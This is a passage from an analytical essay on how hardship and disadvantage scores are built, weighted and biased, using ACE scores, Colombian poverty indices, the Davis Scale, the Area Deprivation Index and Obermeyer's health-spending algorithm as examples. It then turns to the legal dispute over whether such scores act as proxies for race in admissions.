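The adverse childhood experiences (ACE) score is a simple count of hardships that people have taken out of research and applied to individuals. It gives one point for each of ten kinds of childhood harm: physical, emotional and sexual abuse, physical and emotional neglect, violence between adults at home, parents' separation, and living with someone who misused drink or drugs, was mentally ill or went to prison. The ten items do not include poverty. Robert Anda and Vincent Felitti developed the score in the 1990s for a study of patients in California, and found that adults with higher scores had more disease.

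By 2020, some clinics had begun to screen patients with the Adverse Childhood Experience score. Anda, who helped create the score, warned against this with Porter and Brown in *Inside the Adverse Childhood Experience Score* (2020). The score counts how many kinds of harm a person experienced in childhood, but not how severe they were, how often they happened or at what age. A boy whose father beat him every week for ten years can score 1, while a boy who experienced four kinds of briefer, milder harm scores 4. The researchers concluded that applying the average risk for a given score to an individual could greatly overstate or understate that person's risk.

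Baldwin, Caspi and colleagues (2021) then measured the problem in *Population vs Individual Prediction of Poor Health From Results of Adverse Childhood Experiences Screening*. They used two long-running studies, one of 2,232 British children followed to age 18 and one of 1,037 New Zealanders followed to 45. On average, the score predicted poor health. In the British group, each additional kind of harm went with a 14% higher risk of a mental health problem at 18.

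For individuals, the ACE score did little better than guessing. Suppose we pick at random one 18-year-old with a mental health problem and one without, and guess that the one with the higher score has the problem. Baldwin and colleagues' figures imply that we would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For physical health problems, the figure was 60%. The two groups' average scores differ, but their scores overlap so much that one person's score reveals very little about whether that person has a health problem.

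The evidence is strong against using the count to predict what will happen to a person. On the question of who has suffered most, it gives reason only to distrust a count that ignores severity. Neither paper shows that the children with high scores had easy lives, and a girl who went through several of these hardships still went through them even if she is healthy at 18.

### Two official measures of poverty in Colombia

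Colombia has two official ways of combining hardships, and researchers can apply both to the same people. The country's multidimensional poverty index, which follows Alkire and Foster, has 15 indicators in five equally weighted dimensions. It counts a household as poor if its weighted deprivations come to more than 33%. Sisbén, the welfare score, estimates a household's capacity to earn income, and officials treat households in its bottom two groups as poor. The government meant the current version of Sisbén to reflect both income poverty and multidimensional poverty, so one would expect the two measures to agree fairly well.

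*Identificación de la pobreza en Colombia*, by Muñetón-Santa, Pérez Aguirre and Orozco-Arroyave, compared Sisbén with the index on the records of 3.7 million people and found that the two often disagreed. Of these people, 31% were poor according to both measures, 27% according to neither, 38% only according to Sisbén and 5% only according to the index. The measures agreed about 57% of people, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about 45%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been. Here it is (0.574 − 0.447) / (1 − 0.447), or about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers tried other cut-offs and weights for the index, and kappa never rose above 0.36.

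These figures overstate the conflict. Sisbén counted 68% of people as poor and the index 36%, so the two would have classified about a third of the population differently even if they had ranked everyone in the same order. The more troubling figure is the 5% whom Sisbén missed. In the city of Medellín, it missed almost 50,000 people, nearly two-fifths of those who were poor on the index.

Muñetón-Santa and colleagues also recalculated the index with equal weights for all 15 indicators. This change alone reduced the share of people in Medellín counted as poor from 9.6% to 1.8%. Under the official weights, an indicator counts for more if its group contains fewer indicators, so the two education indicators count for 10% each and the five housing indicators for 4% each. A household with an illiterate adult, little schooling, no formal job and no health insurance has four deprivations weighted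 at 10% each, so its total is 40% and it counts as poor. With equal weights, its total is 4/15, or 27%, and it does not. Many poor families in a large city are probably like this household, with decent walls and running water but little education or secure work.

The Medellín results should be read with some caution, because the paper gives two different figures for the share of people there whom Sisbén counts as poor, 27% and about 21%. In the national data, equal weights lowered the total only slightly, from 35.7% to 34.5%. Wolff and de-Shalit would expect a small change like this wherever deprivations cluster. But a designer cannot know in advance whether her population will resemble Colombia as a whole or Medellín, so she should try several sets of weights before anyone's benefits depend on one of them.

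### The Davis scale

The University of California, Davis, medical school built a score mostly from applicants' own circumstances. According to UC Davis Health (2023), the admissions committee had already adopted new criteria but still needed a way to judge grades and test scores against applicants' different opportunities. Researchers in the family medicine department developed the Davis Scale, which runs from 0 to 100.

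Henderson, Jerant and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationships among Self-Designated Disadvantage, Socioeconomic Disadvantage, and Academic Performance*, describe how it works. The scale uses eight items from the national application form for medical schools:

- a waiver of the application fee
- a childhood in an underserved area
- family receipt of public assistance
- family income
- whether the applicant contributed to that income
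- a need-based scholarship for college
- the share of college costs that the family paid
- parents' education

Applicants themselves report everything except the fee waiver, and a missing answer counts as the most advantaged answer. The weights then come from a factor analysis.

The main factor behind the eight items had an eigenvalue (a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for) of 2.60, compared with 0.17 for the next. This is good evidence that the items reflect one underlying thing, but it doesn't show that different hardships share a scale. Six of the eight items concern money, so naturally they rise and fall together. Factor analysis produces a single scale by giving little weight to any hardship that doesn't vary with the rest. If the designers had added the death of a parent, it would probably have received a small weight, because it happens in rich families as well as poor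 ones.

The researchers set the cut-off for disadvantage at a score of 20 because it best matched applicants' answers to a question on the form about whether they considered themselves disadvantaged. Most applicants scored either below 15 or above 50, so the exact cut-off made little difference.

Still, some students who had called themselves disadvantaged scored low on the scale. Among 1,262 students who entered five Californian medical schools between 2011 and 2013, 275 had described themselves this way, and 53 of those scored below 20. Henderson and colleagues suggest that some of the 53 may have experienced abuse, bullying, discrimination, or mental illness or addiction in the family, none of which the scale covers. The 53 also did worst at medical school. After adjustment for background, college grades and entrance test scores, they scored 7.5 points lower than other students on the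 first part of the national licensing exam, on which the average was 233. Students with high scores on the scale did about as well as those with no sign of disadvantage.

So the scale may overlook hardships that affect a student's work at least as much as poverty does. But fifty-three students is a small number, and the researchers had no data on what had happened to them. They also warn against treating such students as academic risks, because that would punish applicants for disclosing a hardship.

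A school that uses the scale also needs an exchange rate between hardship and grades. Fenton, Fiscella and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Medical School Admissions Disparities in an Era of Legal Restrictions*, simulated admissions with grades and test scores adjusted for disadvantage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026) reproduces a slide about the simulation that shows two sizes of adjustment. Without any adjustment, the selected applicants averaged 38.3 on the entrance test, which then had a maximum of 45. The basic adjustment reduced the average to 37.8, and doubling it reduced the average to 36. The doubled adjustment was also the one that removed the racial gap in admissions, so choosing the weight was more than a technical decision.

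It is unclear whether the school still uses the scale. In October 2024, UC Davis Health (2024) described it as a trademarked metric useful in screening applicants. In findings sent to the university on 10 June 2026, the Justice Department called the scale a proxy for race and said the school was still discriminating. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) said it would seek a settlement with any school it had found in violation and sue if talks failed. In its *UC Davis statement on US Department of Justice findings*, UC Davis School of Medicine (2026) rejected the conclusions and called its admissions process individualized and merit-based.

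The UC Davis School of Medicine promises a holistic review on its current application page, *How to Apply to M.D. Program*, but does not mention the scale there. This omission is weak evidence that the school has dropped the scale, because its *Admissions Committee Student Selection Policy*, last reviewed in July 2023, doesn't mention the scale either, and the school was promoting it that summer.

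### Taking the weights from a prediction

One way to avoid arguing about weights is to base them on an outcome, as UCAS did when it built the Multiple Equality Measure from pupils' chances of entering university. If, for example, losing a parent reduces a pupil's chance of going to university by 4 percentage points and growing up poor reduces it by 20, poverty gets five times the weight of bereavement. Anyone with the data can check that figure.

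But the weights show which hardships make university less likely, not which are worse to live through. If the designer had chosen depression at age 30 as the outcome, bereavement might have come out ahead. A hardship can also get a low weight because other people respond to it well. If schools gave bereaved pupils excellent support, their chances of university would recover and the weight for bereavement would shrink, though the pupils' loss would be the same. The weights are also averages, so a pupil whose father's death wrecked her schooling gets the same 4 points as one who coped.

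Predictive weights are still probably the best available for a university that wants to know how much an applicant's grades understate her ability, provided the outcome they predict is suitable. They don't help a university that wants to reward people for what they have endured.

### Asking the public

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen argues that weights are value judgements, and that the public should be able to discuss and challenge them instead of leaving them to experts. Wolff and de-Shalit sought some public input by interviewing about a hundred people in Britain and Israel, including users and providers of social services, about which parts of a good life matter most.

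Some evidence suggests that people can compare very different misfortunes. In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) asked more than 30,000 people in several countries to read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and say which was healthier. The results from each survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where the figure was 0.75. This agreement is a difficulty for the view that such comparisons are meaningless. If health problems as different as blindness and back pain can be placed on one scale, perhaps other hardships, such as bereavement and poverty, can be too.

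However, the respondents were judging health, which is narrower than hardship, and average answers can agree across countries while individuals within each country disagree. They also gave quick survey answers, not the product of the public discussion Sen has in mind. A panel setting weights for university admission would need to see how each set affected real applicants, since few people would guess that a change like the one in Medellín could remove four-fifths of the poor from the count. It would also need members who had been in care or had lost a parent, because a majority can easily undervalue a hardship few of its members have experienced.

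Public weights would be more legitimate than weights chosen by a vendor or a statistician. But the score would not fit the individual any better, since everyone with the same hardship would still get the same points.

### Ranking only the clear cases

A university could instead follow Sen's advice about incomplete rankings and treat one applicant as more disadvantaged than another only if she is worse off on every count. This rule needs no weights and is very hard to object to, but it settles few cases. If hardships were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen people would be worse off on all of three counts a quarter of the time. With six counts, like Landscape's, the figure would be about 3% (1 in 32). Hardships tend to go together, so the real proportions would be higher, but adding more counts always makes a clear result less likely. In the table above, the rule cannot rank any of the three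 applicants against another.

Agreeing on a range of weights would settle more pairs. The rest would need another method, such as a lottery or a person's judgement.

### Reading the file without a total

Many American colleges already decide by judgement. A reader who sees the hardships separately can notice that an applicant's father died a month before the exams, or that a teacher describes a pupil who hardly slept for a year. Of the four methods, only this one considers how a hardship affected the particular person. But it depends on what the applicant chose to disclose and on how well she or her teacher writes.

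Readers also cannot avoid comparing hardships. Under the Davis selection policy, the committee considers each applicant's "entire packet", but a subcommittee still has to produce ranked lists, and the school fills later vacancies from a ranked waiting list. Anyone who ranks one applicant above another has given their hardships relative weights, even if nobody wrote the weights down. Two readers may weigh the same hardships differently, and so may one reader in October and March. For example, the officers who re-read old files for Bastedo and colleagues gave disadvantage more weight than their offices had the first time.

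If a university has time to read carefully, separate values seem better than a total, because averaging can hide an applicant like C. The university can then check its readers using the clear cases, in which two applicants have the same grades and one was worse off on every count. A reader who prefers the other applicant should have to explain why.

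## How bias enters a score through its inputs and its target

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, a score could still be systematically too high or too low for a whole group, which statisticians call bias. A disadvantage score is biased, for example, if Black and white applicants whose lives have been equally hard tend to get different scores. A gap between group averages doesn't by itself show bias. If the score averages 60 for Black applicants and 45 for white applicants, and the Black applicants' lives have been harder by that much, the score is right and equal averages would be wrong. Checking for bias requires another measure of how hard applicants' lives have been, and an institution that had one for everyone would probably not need the score.

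### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals give their sickest patients extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and faster appointments, and use software to choose these patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The product used a patient's insurance records from one year, including diagnoses, treatments and costs, to predict the cost of their care in the next year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically referred patients above the 97th percentile for extra help and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

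The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They compared patients with the same score and counted their active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 on average and white patients had 3.8. The Black patients also had worse results on tests for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease. So a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

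The bias came from the target variable, which was spending. Spending depends on how ill people are, and also on whether they can get to a doctor, pay for treatment and trust the person offering it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the hospital's Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than its white patients. For example, if each chronic illness added $3,000 a year to a white patient's spending and $2,400 to a Black patient's, a hospital that selected everyone with predicted spending of at least $12,000 would select white patients with four or more illnesses, but Black patients only with five or more.

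The software was good at its actual task, predicting costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, which re-examines the case, points out that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. A hospital that checked the predictions against the bills would therefore have found nothing wrong. A university would make a similar mistake if it used UCAS's Multiple Equality Measure, which predicts university entry, to identify poor applicants.

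Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same hospital's data with different targets. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, 26.7% were. Other writers often quote a larger rise from the paper, from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients selected automatically. That rise comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* mistakenly credits it to replacing the proxy. Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, a much smaller increase than in the simulation.

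*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic centre and may not apply elsewhere. That caution is reasonable, but the manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as costs, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. The researchers' paper did not name the manufacturer, so a patient could not learn from it whether her hospital used the product, or which version. According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Congress asked a federal health research agency in 2020 to review algorithms that use race and ethnicity. A review of that kind could miss a lot, because the algorithm Obermeyer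 studied did not use race at all.

### House prices in the Area Deprivation Index

Bias can also come from arithmetic. The Area Deprivation Index (ADI), which the University of Wisconsin maintains, ranks American neighbourhoods of 600 to 3,000 people. It uses 17 census measures, including poverty, schooling, unemployment, overcrowding and home values. To calculate a neighbourhood's score, the Wisconsin team multiplies each measure by a coefficient and adds up the results. Gopal Singh derived the coefficients in a 2003 paper, using measures from the 1990 census that he had first put on a common scale. *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* (Petterson, 2023) reports that the Wisconsin team applied the coefficients to the raw figures.

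A poverty rate is a number between 0 and 1, while a median home value runs to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The coefficient is 0.0977 for the poverty rate and −0.0688 for each dollar of median home value. If a neighbourhood went from having nobody in poverty to having everybody in poverty, its score would rise by 0.0977, the same as if its median home value fell by $1.42.

Take two invented neighbourhoods. In the first, the median household income is $35,000 and the median home is worth $500,000. In the second, income is $90,000 and the median home is worth $150,000. Income also has a coefficient of −0.0977 per dollar, so these two measures contribute

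−(0.0688 × 500,000 + 0.0977 × 35,000) = −37,820

to the first neighbourhood's score and

−(0.0688 × 150,000 + 0.0977 × 90,000) = −19,113

to the second's. A higher score means more deprivation, so the index ranks the second neighbourhood as more deprived, although its households earn more than two and a half times as much. The other 15 measures could move either total by only a few hundred points.

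The usual remedy is to standardise each measure by subtracting the national average and dividing by the standard deviation. A neighbourhood one standard deviation above average then gets a 1, whether the measure is poverty or house prices. Petterson calculated the score of a neighbourhood at the 85th percentile of deprivation on every measure. Home value and income made up 98.8% of the score with raw figures and about 12% after standardising. He also recalculated the whole index from just those two measures, and the result matched the published ranking almost perfectly.

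Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, has used the 85th percentile as a cut-off in one of its payment schemes. The table shows the share of neighbourhoods in four places that reach it under the published index and under Petterson's standardised version.

| Place | Published index | Standardised index |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 0% | 16% |
| California | 1.5% | 16.0% |
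| Ohio | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Kansas | 30% | 13.2% |

Across the country, only 54% of the neighbourhoods that qualified on the standardised index also qualified on the published one.

This comparison proves that the published index is not the broad measure its makers describe, but it does not prove that the standardised version is right. Petterson leaves open whether a repaired index would have any merit. Earlier critics also found some evidence against the published version, which bore little relation to life expectancy within New York, Washington and San Francisco. House prices are also an odd measure of deprivation, whatever weight they are given. Edward Hannan, who studied the index separately in New York State, said in the University at Albany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed* that a $200,000 home means something different in New York City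 than it does upstate. The census also asks only owners what their homes are worth, so a few expensive houses can make an area of poor tenants look comfortable. In the tenth of neighbourhoods with the fewest owners, poverty averaged 21%, yet the median home value was about $350,000, well above the national average of $291,000.

The index's makers replied in *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool* (Powell, Sheehy and Kind, 2023). They called the criticisms opinions that came without a well-validated alternative, and relied on the many studies that link the index to health, which their research centre puts at nearly 1,500. Petterson answers that almost any measure of deprivation predicts health, because the measures all rise and fall together. That seems right. An index of income and house prices would also predict health, but it could still misrank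 poor areas in expensive cities.

The Wisconsin team released a new version in July 2023, with figures smoothed to reduce the effect of small samples, and said that rankings would change very little. Petterson found that about a tenth of neighbourhoods rose by 10 percentiles or more and another tenth fell by as much. The index's correlation with home values was still −0.94, because smoothing does not change the scales of the inputs. Researchers who use the index may not realise any of this. For example, *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* says that poverty, income and education have the most weight, which is a fair reading of Singh's coefficients but is not true of the scores.

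### Medicare's use of the index

The error affects how Medicare distributes money to accountable care organisations (ACOs), groups of doctors and hospitals that keep part of the savings if their patients' care costs less than expected. Some new ACOs get advance payments to help them start, with larger amounts for patients who have low incomes or live in areas above the 85th percentile of the ADI. CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare, reported that 19 new ACOs were receiving more than $20 million in these payments. A separate scheme, ACO REACH, relied on the ADI as its main measure of deprivation, according to Robst, Cogburn and colleagues, who revise the index for use in that scheme. REACH runs until the end of 2026 (Parduhn, 2026, *Soon-to-expire ACO REACH generates more savings for Medicare*).

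In July 2026, CMS (2026) proposed to drop the ADI from the advance payments, citing "methodological issues identified with the ADI metric". From 2028, an ACO would receive $45 a quarter for each patient who is on Medicaid (the health programme for people with low incomes), gets Medicare's low-income subsidy for prescription drugs, or lives in a rural county. It would receive $25 for each of its other patients, and the payments would cover at most 10,000 people. A poor tenant in Washington would count as poor whatever her neighbours' houses cost, provided she had enrolled in one of the programmes. The proposal still uses an area-level measure, because an ACO would also receive $45 for a rich retiree in a rural county.

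CMS issued the final rule on 4 November 2026. Payerchin (2026), in *Accountable care groups welcome final 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*, reports that an association of ACOs praised its "enhancements" to the advance payments. CMS has probably adopted something close to its proposal, but the association's praise alone does not show whether the ADI will be removed. Even under the proposal, the index would remain in use through 2027.

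### Crime estimates that partly measure poverty

An input to a score can be an estimate with its own errors, as Landscape's crime indicator was. The College Board explained in 2024 that the modellers combined seven years of statistics from more than 18,000 police agencies with about 100 socioeconomic variables to estimate the risk of each type of crime separately.

They presumably needed a model because the country has more than 80,000 census tracts, while a police agency usually reports one total for its whole territory. If a city records 5,000 burglaries, the modellers have to divide them among its tracts, and they can use facts about the residents to do it. Two tracts with the same number of actual burglaries could then get different estimates because one is poorer.

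Crime already counted twice in Landscape's neighbourhood average, and this method made the overlap worse. The College Board did not list the 100 variables, but if they included poverty or renting, Landscape counted each one in its own indicator and again in the crime indicator. Suppose two tracts have the same real level of crime, but the model puts the poorer one at the 80th percentile and the other at the 50th. Crime is one-sixth of the average, so the poorer tract gains 30/6 = 5 points for poverty that Landscape had already counted. A supporter of contextual admissions might not mind an error in favour of poor areas, but the same error would work against an applicant from a violent tract whose residents look prosperous in the census.

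Police statistics count only the crimes that the police learn about and record. Federal surveys of victims suggest that the police hear about fewer than half of violent crimes and an even smaller share of thefts. If victims report 60 of 100 burglaries in one neighbourhood and 30 of 100 in another, where people distrust the police, the second neighbourhood looks half as dangerous. Its applicants would get too little credit for living with crime. Heavier policing can have the opposite effect, because officers on the street record offences that nobody would have reported.

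Landscape avoided the worst of this problem by leaving out drug offences, which police mostly find in the areas where they search for them. Murder figures hardly depend on reporting, and most victims of car theft go to the police because their insurers require it. It is hard to tell even the direction of the errors for assault and burglary, and the College Board published no error rates for its estimates.

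### Questions that groups answer differently

Giving everyone the same questionnaire can still produce inaccurate scores for a group whose members answer it differently. American homelessness services have faced this problem with the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which many areas used to rank people for housing. *Scoping review of the characteristics assessed by vulnerability indices* describes a version with 50 yes-or-no questions about housing history, risks, social life, and daily functioning and health, scored from 0 to 20. In a later version, single adults who scored at least 8 qualified for permanent housing with support services.

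Several of the questions concern drugs, jail and mental illness, and the person asking is often a stranger. Suppose two men have the same history, worth 9 points. One answers truthfully. The other denies that he has used drugs or stayed in a psychiatric ward, because he worries about what the agency will do with the information. He scores 7, so only the first man qualifies. People also cannot report an illness that no doctor has diagnosed, which lowers the scores of those who rarely see a doctor.

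*Coordinated Entry Systems* (2019), by Catriona Wilkey and colleagues, compared scores by race in parts of Oregon, Virginia and Washington state. People of colour were 32% less likely than white people to receive a high score. Of the scoring tool's 16 groups of questions, 11 dealt with problems that white respondents were more likely to report.

These results are worrying, but the gap in averages has two possible explanations. Black people may have as many of these problems as white people but report fewer, in which case the tool is biased, or they may really have fewer. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* reports that Black people make up 9% of the population of Los Angeles and 30% of those who are homeless. If poverty and housing discrimination make people homeless who are otherwise in fair health, the average Black person in a shelter could be healthier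 than the average white person there. Deciding between the explanations requires checking both groups' answers against hospital or jail records. In December 2018, a committee in Los Angeles called for research on the tool's effect on Black people. The local homelessness agency then let a research team study the tool's accuracy, its fairness and how staff administered it.

OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the VI-SPDAT, announced at the end of 2020 that it would phase the tool out. No single tool has taken its place. Los Angeles worked with university researchers on a new questionnaire. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, had already replaced the interview in 2020 with a model that uses county records to predict whether a person will go to jail, enter a psychiatric ward or make frequent visits to emergency rooms in the next year. People can no longer lower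 their score by keeping quiet in an interview. But the target has some of the weaknesses that Obermeyer found in spending, because a jail booking depends partly on the police and a psychiatric admission depends on getting care.

### Language models that read applications

A university could also give the whole file to a language model, and then nobody would have chosen the weight on disadvantage. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) used 5 million prompts to test four open models on 30,000 invented applicant profiles. The models consistently favoured applicants of low socioeconomic status over others with the same academic performance. The preference was stronger when the prompt asked for an explanation, and the explanations cited the applicant's background as a reason to compensate.

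Universities that practise contextual admissions have this preference on purpose, so it is not bias in itself. But its size depended on how the researchers asked, so two universities using the same model could give disadvantage quite different weights without either knowing. The four models, which include Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, are far behind those available in late 2026, and current models may not show a preference in the same direction. The experiment also does not measure how accurately a model can guess an applicant's background from her essay, which is the ability that would matter most if a university removed the background data from the file.

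### What an auditor needs

The data an auditor needs depend on the kind of error. Petterson found the fault in the ADI using free census data and a published method, without information about any individual. To check Landscape's crime figures, an auditor would need a very expensive survey of victims, large enough to cover individual census tracts.

To find a wrong target, auditors need each person's score, their group, and a better measure of need than the target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* tells auditors to ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Answering that may not require a full hospital database. The study that re-examined Obermeyer's case compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as targets, using 1,024 patients balanced by race, and reported that a sample of this size was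 enough to identify the least biased target.

But the better measure may share the original bias, because a chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who see doctors less often will look healthier than they are, so Obermeyer's count of illnesses probably understated how sick the Black patients were. Test results are more trustworthy because a blood sugar reading does not depend on a doctor's opinion, but someone still has to order the test.

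The choice of comparison can also create an apparent bias. For example, groups A and B might each have 1,000 people, with 500 disadvantaged people in A and 200 in B. A score that marks 80% of the disadvantaged people and 20% of the others in each group treats the groups identically. It marks 400 disadvantaged people and 100 others in group A, and 160 of each in group B. So 80% of the marked people in group A are disadvantaged, compared with 50% in group B. An auditor who looked only at the marked people would conclude that members of group A had to be worse off to get the same result. Any imperfect score has this effect when one group is more disadvantaged than the other.

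Obermeyer's comparison of patients with the same score is open to this objection because the hospital's Black patients were sicker on average. But the researchers also compared equally ill patients and found that the hospital spent less on the Black patients, which answers much of the objection.

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a model in use produces biased results. Small samples also make bias hard to detect. Suppose a score misses 40% of disadvantaged people in one group and 50% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an auditor needs nearly 400 people from each group who are known to be disadvantaged. A small university would have to pool several years of applicants to find that many from one ethnic minority, and verify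 their circumstances without relying on the score.

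## The dispute over whether a disadvantage score stands in for race

Landscape gave two applicants from the same census tract the same neighbourhood value, even if one was Black and the other white. Opponents of racial preferences in the United States think a college can still discriminate by using such a score, if it does so because it expects to admit more Black applicants and fewer white or Asian American ones. School boards, colleges and many legal scholars reply that schools and colleges may care about poverty and place for their own sake, and that nearly everything connected with poverty in America is also connected with race. The Supreme Court has now agreed to hear a case whose outcome depends on part of this argument, about how a Maryland school district chooses pupils for four selective middle schools.

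### Discrimination by other means

Students for Fair Admissions (2026), the group that won the 2023 case against Harvard, makes the argument against proxies in a brief supporting the Maryland parents. The brief starts with older cases about laws that did not mention race. Alabama's constitution, for example, barred people convicted of crimes of "moral turpitude" from voting. The rule disfranchised about ten times as many Black people as white people, and the men who wrote it had openly said they wanted white supremacy. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1985.

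The group also argues that an official who may not use race can always find another trait that is more common in some racial groups than in others. Its main example is Harvard in the 1920s. The number of Jewish students passing the entrance tests alarmed the university's leaders, so they gave more weight to "character" and other subjective qualities. The Jewish share of the freshman class fell from 28% in 1925 to under 15%. Jews were then less than 4% of the national population, so a court that compared the class with the population would have found nothing wrong.

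This is a powerful example, but it doesn't quite fit the rule the group is attacking, which compares admitted students with applicants rather than with the population. If Harvard turned away Jewish applicants more often than others, that rule might have detected this.

The Pacific Legal Foundation, the libertarian law firm that represents the Maryland parents, applies the same reasoning to policies based on where people live. In *Supreme Court refuses to hear Boston parents challenge to racial discrimination*, its lawyer Chris Kieser calls a Boston plan that allocated school places by ZIP code "a naked proxy for race".

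The US Justice Department adopted this view in a July 2025 memo from the attorney general, Pam Bondi. The memo warns organisations with federal funding against "unlawful proxies", meaning neutral criteria chosen because they correlate with race, or used to help or harm a racial group. One example is recruiting in particular areas mainly because of who lives there. Read literally, the memo still allows a college to favour poor areas because they are poor. The memo is guidance, not law, but the department can threaten an institution's federal money. In June 2026 the department called the Davis Scale, the medical school's measure of applicants' hardship, a proxy for race.

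### Poverty and place as lawful concerns

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defends the opposite view, and Students for Fair Admissions quotes her as an example of what it opposes. She argues that a university may adopt race-neutral policies to enrol more minority students, because such policies do not treat anyone differently on the basis of race. Unlike a racial preference, a poverty preference gives the same treatment to two applicants who differ only in race, so a poor white applicant gains as much as a poor Black one.

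Supporters add that if a correlation with race were enough to condemn a policy, it would also condemn free school lunches and public health insurance for the poor. Opponents mostly accept this argument and say they object to the motive behind the score. They answer the earlier argument, that a score treats equally disadvantaged people of different races alike, by pointing out that a poll tax also treated a poor white man and a poor Black man alike.

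Some conservative judges have also encouraged neutral policies. In 2007 Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the deciding vote against racial school assignments, but wrote that districts could still pursue diversity by choosing where to build schools and how to draw their catchment areas. In 2023 Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the decision against Harvard, but noted that governments could still undo the effects of past discrimination in ways that do not classify people by race. Students for Fair Admissions itself argued at the Harvard trial that the university should try preferences for poor applicants instead of racial ones.

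Asian American organisations are on both sides of the Maryland case. The Asian American Coalition for Education supports the parents, while Asian Americans Advancing Justice-AAJC wants the case dismissed. In the latter's *Civil Rights Groups File Amicus Brief in Support of Dismissing Montgomery County*, a lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund says the old admissions system had also deprived "underserved Asian American students" of an equal chance. Asian American children at poor schools gain from the new rules, though the parents' figures suggest there are fewer of them than at rich schools.

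### How closely Landscape's values track race

Race was not an input to Landscape, but the values still tracked it closely. Howell and colleagues give the racial composition of American students who finished high school in 2020:

| Group | Least challenging tenth of neighbourhoods | Most challenging tenth |
|---|---|---|
| White | about 67% | 8.5% |
| Hispanic | 10% | 47% |
| Black | 4% | 30% |

A college trying to guess a student's race from this would still do badly. Suppose there are 100,000 students, 13,000 of them Black, with 10,000 students in each tenth. The most challenging tenth then has 3,000 Black students. If a college treated everyone in that tenth as Black, it would be wrong about 7,000 of them and would miss 10,000 of the 13,000 Black students. These error rates are about as bad as those of POLAR, the British measure of university entry by area, when universities use it to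 find poor pupils.

The college would have more success favouring Black and Hispanic applicants together, since they make up 77% of the tenth. It could also be fairly sure that an applicant from that tenth was not white.

A proxy that is poor at identifying the race of individuals can still change the racial makeup of an entering class. A college that filled 100 places at random from the most challenging tenth would expect 30 Black and 47 Hispanic students, compared with 4 and 10 if it drew from the least challenging tenth. Critics are mostly worried about these totals, so the score's weakness in individual cases does not answer them. But no selective college admits at random, and how much a realistic preference changes the totals is an empirical question.

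### What simulations of class-based admission find

In *What Levels of Racial Diversity Can Be Achieved with Socioeconomic-Based Affirmative Action?*, Sean Reardon and colleagues (2018) simulated students applying to colleges. They found that preferences for poorer applicants could not by themselves produce as much racial diversity as racial preferences did. Combining them with recruitment aimed at minority students might come close, but would probably be expensive. The Bondi memo also warns against that kind of recruitment.

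The shortfall has two main causes. Most poor Americans are not Black, so a preference for poor applicants also benefits many people of other races. Black students also have lower average test scores than other students with the same family income, so they make up a smaller share of the poor applicants whom a selective college would consider. A score that also counts wealth and neighbourhood should do somewhat better than income alone, because Black families typically have less wealth and live in poorer areas than white families with the same income.

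At the Harvard trial, an expert for Students for Fair Admissions simulated admitting a class with no racial preferences, a large preference for disadvantaged applicants, and no advantage for the children of alumni and donors. The Black share of the class fell from 14% to about 10%, while the Hispanic and Asian American shares rose. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought the simulated class nearly replicated the existing one, but the lower courts thought it lost too many Black students. Both descriptions are defensible, because the drop was about 4% of the whole class but more than a quarter of its Black students.

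In the simulation behind the Davis Scale, by contrast, doubling the adjustment for disadvantage closed the racial gap but lowered the average test score. So a class-based score can sometimes match the racial results of a racial preference, if the university gives it enough weight and accepts lower test scores. This helps to explain why the Justice Department is interested in the size of a weight. A university has a good defence if it doubles a weight because the first version found too few poor applicants, but a much weaker one if it does so because the first version left a racial gap, even if the final formula is the same.

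The limited evidence from real admissions suggests that modest scores change racial totals very little. Julie Park, defending Landscape, pointed out that it did not increase racial diversity. It therefore seems wrong to call Landscape a racial preference in disguise on the basis of its results, and the critics' argument depends on why colleges chose it.

### From Harvard to the exam schools

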